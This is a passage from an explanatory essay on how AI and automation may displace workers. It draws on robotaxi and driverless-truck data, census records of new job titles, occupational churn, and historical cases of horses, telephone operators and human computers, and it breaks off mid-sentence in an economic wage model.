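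Robotaxis are now an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States. Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in spring 2026 (Oh 2026, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). By September it had opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The investment research site Sacra puts its fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in early November.

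Waymo's rides have grown less steadily than its mileage. The forecasting site FutureSearch notes that Waymo was still quoting "over half a million trips each week" on 17 November, much the same as in March, although its weekly driverless mileage had risen by about half since the second quarter. In California, where companies report detailed figures to a regulator, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But its cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove there in the third quarter, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new areas.

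Few jobs are at stake so far. If a full-time taxi driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, half a million rides are a week's work for about 6,250 drivers. Some of those riders would otherwise have driven themselves, so probably fewer drivers lost work.

Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora, one of the leading developers, had covered 440,000 miles with its autonomous trucks by June 2026 (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). A long-distance driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so that is about four years' work for one person. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of 2026, and the trucking company Hirschbach plans to add 500 to its fleet in 2027 and 2028, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to build trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner,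 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). Kodiak, a rival, had not started driverless long-distance service by September but expected to by the end of the year, and said its safety case was 93% complete (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak*).

Those fleets are tiny compared with the 2.6 million truck drivers of 2010, but each truck could do more than one person's work. CFi.CN reports that Aurora expects 200 trucks to earn revenue at a rate of about $80 million a year, at a little over $2 a mile. That is nearly 200,000 miles a year per truck, about twice what a human driver covers, because the software can drive while a human would have to sleep.

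Regulation could slow the change. In August, California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### What a driver does besides driving

People who expect drivers to keep their jobs point out that the work also includes inspecting the vehicle, securing the load, refuelling, handling paperwork, backing into awkward loading bays and sorting out problems with customers. In *Who's Gonna Drive You Home?*, Brunner (2026) argues that the last few percent of driving, such as roadworks, bad weather and unpredictable people, has proved the hardest part to automate, and that companies still need staff to monitor and oversee driverless vehicles remotely.

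Waymo's experience this year offers some support. The company stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. In the third quarter, its remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times for every 100 rides.

That remaining work would employ far fewer people, though. If each of those stops took half an hour of staff time, which is probably an overestimate, they would add up to about 156 full-time jobs. At two rides an hour, the quarter's 4.08 million rides would have required about 3,900 full-time human drivers. The 156 jobs don't include time spent waiting for calls or the work of cleaning, charging and repairing the cars, but taxis with human drivers need cleaning and repairs too.

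Demand would have to be very elastic to fill that gap, as a rough calculation from Aurora's prices shows. Aurora aims to charge more than $2 a mile when it runs the truck itself, and more than $0.85 a mile for a subscription to the driving system alone, which it calls "driver as a service". The other costs of haulage therefore come to roughly $1.15 a mile. If software did the driving for free and a fifth of a truck driver's work remained, the price of freight would fall by only about 42%, but freight would have to grow fivefold to keep the same number of people employed. That would take an elasticity of about 2.9, which is within the range Bessen found for young industries but far above what he found for mature ones.

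How much work automation would leave for people varies between driving jobs. A long-distance trucker spends most of the day on the highway, which is where Kodiak's founder wants to start, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). People could still handle the streets at either end of the trip, as horse drivers once carried goods to and from the railway station. A parcel driver spends much of the day finding doors and carrying boxes to them, and a self-driving van would leave those tasks in place. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, though, the job would then be open to people without a driving licence, and the extra applicants would tend to push its pay down.

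## How new occupations enter the lists

Economists estimate how many existing jobs are new by looking for *new work*, meaning job titles that appear in a later edition of the census index of occupations but not in earlier ones. The usual estimate is that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. A direct count in 2026 suggests that the true figure is much lower, which would weaken its support for the stagecoach argument.

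### How a title gets into the index

In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright listed their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle". In 1910, seven years after their first flight, they each wrote "Inventor, aeroplane". The Census Bureau did not recognise "Airplane designer" until 1950, according to MIT News' *Most work is new work, US census data shows*.

The Census Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations* explains that a title enters the index after people have reported it many times, so the delay is part of the procedure. Coding clerks tell their managers about answers that fit no listed title, and the managers decide whether the work is common enough to include. The Bureau added "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010, although people did all three jobs before then.

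An occupation listed in the index does not get its own count, because the published figures cover only the much broader occupation codes. In 2000 the bureau put AI specialists under "computer scientists and systems analysts", so the figures did not show them separately. Getting a separate category can take much longer. Doulas, who support women before, during and after childbirth, had been working for decades before there were enough of them to get one in the early 2010s, according to Quartz's *These are the 46 newest jobs identified by the US government*.

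### Comparing one edition with the next

Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, pioneered the use of these lists to measure new work. He compared the 1990 and 2000 census indexes, and the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a Labor Department handbook that described the tasks in each job. Public census files give each worker's occupation code but not the title the worker wrote down, so Lin had to estimate how many people held the new titles. He assumed that the share of an occupation's workers in new work matched the share of its titles that were new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work.

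In *New Frontiers* (2022), Autor, Chin and colleagues extended this to eight decades by comparing successive editions of the census index from 1930 to 2018. The bureau does not mark its additions, and it also rewords old titles, adds variants and removes gendered forms. So the researchers used software to pick out candidates and reviewed them by hand. They kept a title if it added a specialism, a method or tool, or a professional requirement. "Clinical psychologist" counted as new in 1950 because the earlier list had only "psychologist". "Software applications developer" did not count, because "software developer" was already there.

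They also compared the entry dates with how often the titles appeared in millions of digitised books. The typical new title entered the index in about the decade when books used it most relative to older titles, or slightly before that. An entry date therefore shows roughly when a job became common, which may be long after someone first did it.

About 60% of employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. Some of the titles, such as wind turbine technician, came with a technology. Others, such as tattooer, hypnotherapist and conference planner, probably reflect changing tastes and rising incomes.

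From 1940 to 1980, much new work appeared in middle-wage factory and office jobs. After 1980 it also shifted in kind, appearing mainly in well-paid professional jobs and, for people who had not been to college, in low-paid personal and health services. A displaced factory worker in 1960 could hope to find new kinds of work at about his old wage, but one in 1995 more often had to choose between studying for a profession and taking a pay cut.

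### What a direct count found

Lin's method works well only if new titles attract about as many workers as old ones. Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation with nine old titles and one new one. The method assigns 10,000 of them to the new title, even if only 500 people hold it.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, could test this because they had access to confidential survey answers. They matched the job descriptions that about 18 million workers gave in the American Community Survey, in 2011 and from 2014 to 2023, to the closest titles in the index. Of these workers, 18.3% held titles added since 1970. The share is about one in three by Lin's method.

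The method's overestimates were proportionally largest in sales, in farming and mining, and in transport. One likely reason is that most people in an occupation like truck driving use a few old titles, even if the index lists many specialised ones. The method underestimated only health services.

Nobody has directly counted 21st-century workers in titles added since 1940. If the same discount applied, the 60% would fall to about a third. The right correction is probably smaller, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to attract workers and the matching rules treated any doubtful match as old work. A figure between a third and 60% would still be a lot of new work, but it might not be a majority.

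The survey answers also show who gets the new titles. The researchers compared workers in the same occupation, industry and county, with similar personal characteristics. Those with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than those who had only finished high school. People aged 55 to 64 were 0.8 points less likely to be in new work than people under 30. That age gap is small compared with the average likelihood of 18.3%, so new work does not seem closed to older people.

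New work tends to go to people who have had it before. Autor and colleagues traced some workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Of those in new work in 1940, 19% were in new work again in 1950, compared with 7% of the other traced workers.

New titles also pay slightly better. Similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county earned about 1.8% more if their title was new, and about 3.8% more if the title was linked to a new technology. The extra pay was largest for the newest titles:

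| When the title entered the index | Pay compared with similar workers in titles from before 1970 |
|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7% higher |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6% higher |
| 1970–1980 | 0.8% lower |

Autor and his co-authors think that new work pays more because few people yet know how to do it, and that the advantage fades as others learn. They acknowledge that more capable people may simply be more likely to take new jobs.

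### Which inventions bring new titles

*New Frontiers* also examines why some occupations gain titles and others do not. It uses the full text of American patents to link each patent to occupations in two ways.

To find inventions that help workers produce something, which they call *augmentation*, the researchers compared patents with the titles in the census index, which mostly describe what an occupation provides. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matched the category that contains "technician, fingernail". To find inventions that replace workers, which they call *automation*, they compared patents with the task descriptions in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched mail handlers. The software compared meanings as well as exact words. The researchers kept the closest 15% of matches, and one patent can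 count as both augmentation and automation.

Among occupations in the same broad field, those with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 1.9% more new titles over a decade. Automation patents made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for augmentation patents. This adjustment matters because occupations that have many patents of one kind usually have many of the other.

Rising demand for an occupation could produce both patents and new titles, so the researchers also used breakthrough patents from twenty years earlier to predict later inventions. Those breakthroughs came too early to be a response to the later demand. With this method, 10% more augmentation patents still led to roughly 1.4% to 1.6% more new titles, and automation still brought no new titles.

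The link between augmentation patents and new titles may be partly circular. The researchers identified augmentation patents using all of an occupation's titles, including the new ones, so once "technician, fingernail" joined the list, patents about fingernails were more likely to match that occupation. The employment results are less open to this problem, because the index does not determine how many people work in an occupation. Over four-decade periods, occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 0.15% more jobs, and those with 10% more automation patents lost about 0.23%. These effects are small but in the expected directions. Elevator operators, for example, had far more exposure to automation than to augmentation between 1940 and 1980.

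New occupations depend on demand as well as invention. Occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports after 1990 gained fewer new titles, while those that served growing age groups gained more. Government spending can also add new titles. During the Second World War the United States paid for large factories in places that had few before, and by 1950 the share of workers in new titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in comparable ones. Nearly all of the difference came from titles linked to technology. People who already lived there in 1940 took many of the new jobs.

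### New names and new work

A new title can describe work that people already did. Restaurants employed people who chose and served wine long before the census index listed sommeliers. Deming, an economist who studies occupational change, suspects that some of the growth in the number of managers comes from employers giving supervisors a grander title.

The bureau's own editing can also create titles. It once listed only "Ironworker", then added separate entries for ironworkers on roads and on steel reinforcement, along with a leftover entry for all other ironworkers. *New Frontiers* treated such leftover entries as new. In their 2026 study, Autor and his co-authors reclassified them as old, because so many people's answers matched these general titles that they inflated the count. The number of titles added also depends on the bureau's diligence. It added few in the 1990 and 2010 editions,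 which the researchers attribute to its priorities at the time and not to a lack of new kinds of work.

New work can also appear under old titles, which would make the estimates too low. A grocer's driver who switched to a truck, for example, probably kept his old census code. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, looked for such changes in the text of job advertisements from 1950 to 2000. They found that American work shifted from routine tasks towards analysis and dealing with people, and that a substantial part of the shift happened within narrowly defined job titles, where a count of new titles would miss it.

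*Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon, 2026) compares official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a new task. Removing differences in punctuation, word endings and the like cut the number of distinct descriptions from 134,897 to 98,937. Some descriptions of the same activity still counted as distinct, such as "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items". A task can also be new to one occupation but common in others. Wages tended to grow faster in occupations that gained tasks nobody else did, and more slowly in those that gained widely shared tasks. This is a correlation, but it suggests that adding tasks to a job does not by itself make the job more valuable.

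A larger problem for the stagecoach argument is that new work is not always additional work. A "solar photovoltaic electrician" is an electrician who specialises in solar panels, and many of these people would have wired houses if the solar industry had never existed. The number of people in new titles therefore shows that the kinds of work people do have kept multiplying, but not how many jobs would be missing without the new work. A forecaster needs the latter figure to compare with the number of jobs a machine removes.

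This may not continue, either. In the simple comparison, the link between augmentation patents and new job titles was about half as strong after 1980 as before. In the version that used earlier breakthroughs, it was about a fifth weaker. According to Autor and colleagues, the effect of automation on employment seems to have grown over the same period, while the effect of augmentation did not. New tasks help workers only while people are better or cheaper at them than machines, and AI puts that assumption in doubt.

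### Churn

New titles show that work has become more varied, but not how quickly people shift from one kind of work to another. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measure that with *churn*. They work out each occupation group's share of employment at the start and end of a period, take the size of the change whether it is a rise or a fall, and add up the changes:

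churn = sum of |share at the end − share at the start|

Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8% of employment in 2012 to 9.1% in 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Churn counts each shift twice, once in the group that loses share and once in the group that gains it, so a churn of 10 points means that at least 5% of employment has moved between groups.

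The result depends on how broad the groups are. The census counts of American drivers in the 1920s show by how much:

| Share of all workers | 1920 | 1930 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | 0.98% | 0.25% | −0.73 |
| Bus, taxi and truck drivers | 0.68% | 2.00% | +1.32 |
| Both as one group | 1.65% | 2.24% | +0.59 |

Teamsters and motor drivers add 0.73 + 1.32 = 2.05 points to churn if they are counted as separate groups, but only 0.59 if they are counted as one. Deming and his co-authors use 20 broad groups, one of which is transport workers, so that they can compare periods as far back as 1880. Most of the change from horses to trucks therefore cancels out in their figures.

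Even with such broad groups, they found large differences between periods:

| Period | Churn | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1880–1900 | Higher than in any decade of the computer age | Farming's share of jobs fell by nearly 8 points |
| 1940–1970 | The highest on record | Farming fell by more than 13 points; transport fell from 15% to 8%; professional and office work grew quickly |
| 1990–2019 | Among the lowest on record | Slow change across most groups |
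| 2010–2022 | The highest since the 1970s | Sales and office work shrank; business and technical work grew |

The period from 1990 to 2017 was the most stable in nearly 150 years, which conflicts with the belief that computers had already brought change at record speed. During part of that period, the public worried about a forecast that computers could soon take over almost half of American jobs.

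The comparisons are rough, though. The 1880–1900 figure covers two decades, because the researchers had no data for 1890, and the most recent figure covers twelve years. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost every earlier decade, so most of the jump came in the three years that included the pandemic. Deming and colleagues say it is unclear whether the faster pace will last. The series also joins several crosswalks, and the points where they join can look like real changes in what people do.

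The researchers attribute the fall in transport's share from 15% to 8% between 1940 and 1970 to the move from railways to motor vehicles. Over the same period, the share of workers who drove people or goods by road fell only from about 3.7% to 3.1%, so most of the loss was among other transport workers.

### How slowly the official lists move

Recent official lists of occupations appear to change little. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, compared editions of three of them. Between 2018 and 2022, 96% of occupations stayed unchanged in the European Union's list and 86% in O*NET, the American database of job tasks that replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. In China's list, 90% stayed unchanged between 2015 and 2022.

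The tasks within occupations changed much more than the lists of occupations did. Among O*NET occupations that the researchers could match one to one, 46% had a different set of tasks in 2022 than in 2018. Some of the largest changes were among hand packers, team assemblers, dietitians and advertising managers. Part of the change may come from editing of the task lists, for the reasons that apply to "Counts bananas".

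The American standard, the SOC, changes about once a decade. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the White House budget office published a notice for the last revision in July 2016 and its final decisions on 28 November 2017, for use from 2018. That edition split a catch-all group of computer occupations into five, including web and digital interface designers, and merged some shrinking shoe and leather trades. The next edition is due in 2028, so on the same timetable the budget office would settle it in late 2027.

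The 2018 list has no code for AI work, and it is not obvious that it needs one. Nordfors (2026), in *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, looked for an AI occupation in 8.2 million American résumés written between August 2022 and January 2026. He works for BOLD, the company whose résumé-writing tools produced the data. His test has three steps:

1. He checks whether people use certain terms together more often than chance would explain. To find out what chance would produce, he shuffles each term at random among the résumés 200 times.
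2. He checks whether the people who use those terms also resemble one another in the rest of their résumés.
3. He removes the terms and looks at whether the people still form a group.

Nordfors argues that in a real occupation, the shared vocabulary and the group of people reinforce each other. His method correctly identified two established occupations. For AI, it found that a shared vocabulary formed quickly in early 2024, but its users never became a distinct group. Data engineers, project managers and marketers all added AI terms to their résumés and continued their existing careers. The older community of AI specialists stopped being distinct as the tools became common. Nordfors concludes that AI is a technology spreading through many occupations rather than an occupation of its own.

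Résumés show what people want employers to think they can do, and people who use a résumé-writing service may not be typical. The résumé finding also seems to conflict with LinkedIn's data, which ranked "AI engineer" as the fastest-growing job title of 2025. Both can be right if the title is growing quickly from a small base. The résumé data end in January 2026, so an occupation could have formed since then.

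Nordfors suggests that an official "AI engineer" category might help create the occupation by giving people a name to organize around. The idea is plausible because official categories guide training courses and job advertisements, but it fits poorly with his theory that an occupation needs no classification system to hold it together.

A new code would also make job counts harder to compare over time. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University found AI work spread across 54 SOC codes. If the 2028 edition gathered some of those workers into one category, their old categories would shrink even if no one lost a job. The number of software developers, which many people will be watching for signs that AI is taking jobs, could fall in 2028 partly because the government had reclassified some of them.

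## Where the comparison weakens for office and professional work

Truck drivers kept their jobs because engines could pull a load but couldn't steer it. Office and professional workers also earn much of their pay by making decisions, and AI can now make many of those decisions. The change from horses to trucks had four features that helped workers, and each may be missing with AI:

| From horses to trucks | With AI |
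|---|---|
| Engines supplied power, and people kept the work that took judgement | AI can do much of the work that takes judgement |
| Displaced workers could move to trades that trucks barely touched | AI reaches many occupations at once, including those that displaced workers would move to |
| People did the new tasks that motor vehicles created | AI may do the new tasks too |
| The change took about a generation | The change may take a few years |

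### Machines that exercise judgement

Horses and engines both needed a person to control them. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) raises the question of what will happen to people who own no property once humans are "no longer the only plausible source" of such control.

An accountant or a lawyer mostly judges information and acts on it, so a machine that can do the same competes with them directly. *The End of Work?* (2026), an optimistic essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that AI tools already draft contracts and write a large share of software code. But the essay distinguishes an AI that can draft a good legal brief from a law firm that has reorganised itself to do without most of its lawyers. Clients also pay a lawyer for judgement and trust, and to have someone who can take responsibility.

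The economist Brian Albrecht adds in *You are not a horse* (2026) that one error in surgery or structural engineering can destroy the value of the rest of the work, so customers care about the cost of each successful result. They will therefore pay a person to supervise even a very cheap AI. This protects the supervisor's job only while the supervisor catches the AI's errors. After that, the job depends on law and custom.

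### Many occupations at once

Teamsters who left the trade in the 1920s most often became labourers or farmers, jobs that trucks had little effect on. But an accounts clerk's nearest alternatives are other office jobs, which the same AI can also affect. Albrecht cites an early estimate that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. Ten percent is a low threshold, and "affect" includes helping a worker as well as replacing one, so the estimate is evidence that the effects could be widespread, not that jobs will be lost.

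The English riots of 1830 show why alternative work matters. Farm labourers rioted against threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work, but areas with more alternative work had few riots or none. The economist Ben Jones of Northwestern University tells the story in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Machines were not the labourers' only grievance. They were also very poor, had lost access to common land and could not vote.

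### Who does the new tasks

Economists usually answer fears about machines by pointing to new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give a precise way to state both the answer and its weakness. Total pay depends on two things:

total pay = labour's share of income × total income

Labour's share depends on how many of the economy's tasks people do. In a simplified version of the model, the economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks. People do 65 and machines do 35, so labour's share is 65%.

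Three things can then happen:

1. Machines take over 10 of the 65 tasks, and labour's share falls to 55%. This is the *displacement effect*.
2. Production becomes cheaper, so total income rises. Total pay returns to its old level if income grows by about 18%, because 65 ÷ 55 is 1.18. This is the productivity effect.
3. Ten new tasks appear that people do better than machines, and they take the place of ten old tasks that machines did. Labour's share returns to 65%. This is the *reinstatement effect*.

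Motor vehicles displaced teamsters, made haulage cheaper and created work for mechanics and petrol station attendants. If AI does the ten new tasks, labour's share stays at 55%. New kinds of work would keep appearing, perhaps faster than ever, but people wouldn't get the jobs.

Reinstatement had already weakened before today's AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American employment grew more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth slowed.

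Their earlier work also suggests why reinstatement might recover. Automation makes workers cheaper to hire, which gives firms a reason to invent tasks for them. But this works only while a person costs less than an AI that could do the same new task. If the AI is cheaper, firms have more reason to invent tasks for AI. How quickly AI learns a new task matters too. People had years to build careers as car mechanics, for instance, because no machine could learn the trade from examples.

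### Change within a working life

If an occupation's workers are spread evenly between the ages of 22 and 62, about 2.5% retire each year. An employer who stops hiring can halve the workforce in 20 years without dismissing anyone. If the employer wants to halve it in five years, only an eighth of the original workers will retire in that time, and another three-eighths have to leave some other way.

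New technology has often spread slowly enough for much of the decline in an occupation to come through retirement. The equipment that replaced telephone operators dates from the late nineteenth century, but the American telephone company AT&T began recommending the change only in 1917 and finished it in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that connecting calls was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Each exchange needed two or three years of preparation, including new telephones, numbers and directories.

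Most offices already have computers, so AI doesn't require new equipment to be installed for every customer. But firms still have to reorganise, and a hospital can't quickly change who is legally responsible for its patients. Resistance may also slow the change. AEI quotes Jones's argument that owners of old equipment and workers with old skills would try to block growth so fast that it made both worthless. These are reasons to expect delay, but a five-year delay would be of limited help to a forty-year-old worker, who would still be about twenty years from retirement.

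### The driver or the horse

Horses did much worse than drivers, and some economists have compared workers to horses. In 1983 the Nobel Prize winner Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the role of farm horses had, "to the point where they were all replaced by tractors" (Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*).

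Horses kept their work through one new machine after another until the engine arrived. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the comparison, gives several English examples, including canals. A horse can move about 50 times as much weight towing a canal boat as pulling a cart, and people expected canals to put horses out of work, but England's demand for horses held steady or grew.

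Railways destroyed the stagecoach business wherever they competed with it. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also created local haulage work, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Someone writing in 1900 could therefore have made the stagecoach argument about horses. Coach horses had lost their work, but far more horses worked in transport than before, and predictions of the end of the working horse had been wrong for 70 years. In their 2015 article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine economists of the time dismissing such fears as the "lump of equine labor fallacy".

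The number of American horses rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Albrecht. The human population grew at about the same rate, so there was roughly one horse for every four people in both years. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms, down 89% from 1920.

Canals and railways each took over some of the horse's tasks and made others more valuable, but the engine eventually took over nearly all of them. This was hard to see for a long time because early tractors did some jobs badly. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light work. As late as 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor but no horses.

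The history of horses also weakens the textbook argument that work can't run out because human wants have no limit. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900, but this growth didn't preserve horses' jobs. Unlimited wants guarantee work only for the people, animals or machines that can satisfy them most cheaply or that customers prefer.

According to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a newspaper column on Leontief's argument, feeding horses fewer oats, the equivalent of cutting their wages, might have delayed their replacement by tractors but would not have stopped it.

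*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) gives the best-known reply from economic theory, which is that people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, and horses did not. A displaced teamster could learn to drive a truck or run a shop, while horses had no other kind of work to move into. The reply is correct about every machine before AI. For AI, it is a forecast that people will keep their advantage in these tasks.

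Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own machines, vote and revolt, and none of these differences depends on what AI can do. Alaska, for example, pays each eligible resident a yearly dividend, $1,884 in 2014, from a fund built on oil revenue. Such payments could replace lost wages, but they wouldn't give anyone a job. Without a policy like Alaska's, ownership offers little protection, because the poorest half of people in any country own about 5% of its wealth.

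An office worker is in the driver's position as long as their job, or another job they could get, includes valuable work that AI can't do or is too expensive to use for. When that stops being true, the worker is in the horse's position. We can't predict which will happen from the number of tasks AI does today, since horses lost many tasks and still prospered for 70 years.

### Telephone operators

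Telephone operators are a closer precedent than stagecoach drivers, because they worked indoors, handled information and lost their main task to a machine within minutes. Leontief himself used them as an example in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), which reports that handling one million long-distance calls took several thousand operators in about 1950 and several hundred a decade later.

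The best evidence concerns the switch from hand-connected local calls to dial telephones. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators. AT&T did not employ Black operators until after 1940. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, so perhaps one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the switch to dial telephone service in 2,845 cities that had up to 100,000 people in 1920. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. The dates came from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Because similar cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare places with and without dial. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

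To follow individual telephone operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses, which is hard because most women changed their surnames when they married. Using family trees that amateur genealogists had put online, they traced about one operator in six from one census to the next, and they weighted the results to make the sample more representative. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, then compared cities with and without dial service.

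Ten years later, operators whose city had switched had done worse:

- They were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, which cut the usual rate of staying by about a third.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. That accounts for more than half of the operator jobs this age group lost.
- Those who still worked were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of comparable operators in other cities.
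- They were about 10 points more likely to have moved down to a lower-paying occupation.

A 1933 government survey found that, of 78 operators who had lost their jobs, the telephone company had rehired 18 a year later and 33 had found work in other industries. About a third were in neither group. Many of the operators had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. Switching to dial cut the number of young operators by 50% to 80%, but the share of young women with jobs barely changed. It rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. If nobody had found other work, the share would have fallen by 0.66 points. That is 1.6 standard errors below the estimate, so a loss of that size is unlikely but not ruled out.

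Growth in other jobs offset most of the decline in operator work. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 and in restaurants by 0.8. Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial jobs with similar pay, but teenagers more often became waitresses and earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in wages, although their data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

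Most of the extra secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as an example of the reinstatement effect, and suggest that the telephone company may have been outbidding other employers for the same women.

Recovery varied with the local economy. After dial telephones arrived, fewer young women had jobs in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Young women also did worse in manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men.

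Dial telephones eliminated most telephone operator jobs. The next generation found work, but many of the women who already had the jobs suffered, even in a trade with very high turnover. But dial took only about 2% of one group's jobs, one city at a time, and did not automate typing or waiting tables. Feigenbaum and Gross expect most automation today to arrive more gradually than dial did, which would give young people more time to choose other careers. The case offers little reassurance if AI arrives quickly and reaches secretarial work in the same year as telephone work.

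### Typists and human computers

Secretarial and typing jobs absorbed women who would otherwise have become telephone operators, but much of that work later disappeared too. From the 1980s, personal computers let managers type and correct their own letters. A woman who became a typist instead of an operator in 1930 could have retired before then, because automatic telephone switching and the personal computer arrived about half a century apart.

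Human computers resembled today's professionals even more closely. Before electronic computers, observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed people, many of them women, as "computers" to do long calculations by hand. Jones estimates that an average person takes about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. A smartphone can do about 500 billion such multiplications in that minute, for about one five-thousandth of the cost.

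Greater demand for calculation could not save the job of human computer, because machines did the entire task. Some human computers found better jobs in related work. The US Army picked six of its own to program ENIAC, an early electronic computer, although six careers are little evidence of what happened to the others. The work around calculation also grew. Jones says in the Kellogg Insight podcast *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026) that some of the statistical analysis he does in a minute would take him a lifetime by hand. Economists still have to choose the question, find the data and interpret the answer.

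Machines have taken over skilled mental work before, and more people came to work with numbers. But those machines only calculated. An AI that can also choose the question and interpret the answer would take over the tasks those machines left to economists.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Some economists think people would have useful work even if AI became better at everything, because people would still have a *comparative advantage* in some tasks. This means they would give up less other work to do those tasks than AI would. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, who used this principle in 2015 to argue that most workers would still have useful tasks.

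The essay then uses horses to test the argument:

| | Can plough in a day | Or can haul in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles |

The tractor is better at both ploughing and hauling. But each acre it ploughs means 10 fewer ton-miles of hauling, compared with only 5 for the horse. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Suppose a farmer has one horse and one tractor and needs to plough three acres a day. If the tractor ploughs all three, it has time to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of them, the tractor can haul 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, which earns $1 at an assumed price of 10 cents per ton-mile. If the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it, even though it still has its comparative advantage.

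The same limit applies to people. If an AI needs h hours to do what a person does in one hour, and an hour of the AI's time costs r dollars, no employer who regards the results as equal will pay more than

highest hourly wage = h × r

Suppose an AI does an hour of bookkeeping in three minutes and costs $4 an hour to run. A human bookkeeper could then earn at most 20 cents an hour. But if other firms had such valuable uses for AI that they bid its price up to $400 an hour, the bookkeeper could earn up to $20 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore supports a living wage only if AI capacity stays scarce compared with the uses for it.

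Cheap AI would also make goods cheaper, so a low wage would buy more. In Jones's example of a shoemaker who competes with machines, shoes sell for less, but so does everything else the shoemaker buys. Horses became cheaper to feed when the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. They were still replaced, possibly because stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper in the same way. The equivalent cost for people would be housing, if machines don't make it cheaper.

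A small model in the discussion below the essay shows what wages would depend on. Firms can use equipment together with workers, or in robots that need no workers:

output = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1 − α) + A_r × K_r

L is the number of workers, and K_h and K_r are the equipment that goes to workers and to robots. A_h and A_r measure how productive each method is, and α is usually about two-thirds. Firms put equipment wherever it earns more, so better robots draw equipment away from workers. The wage then changes in proportion to

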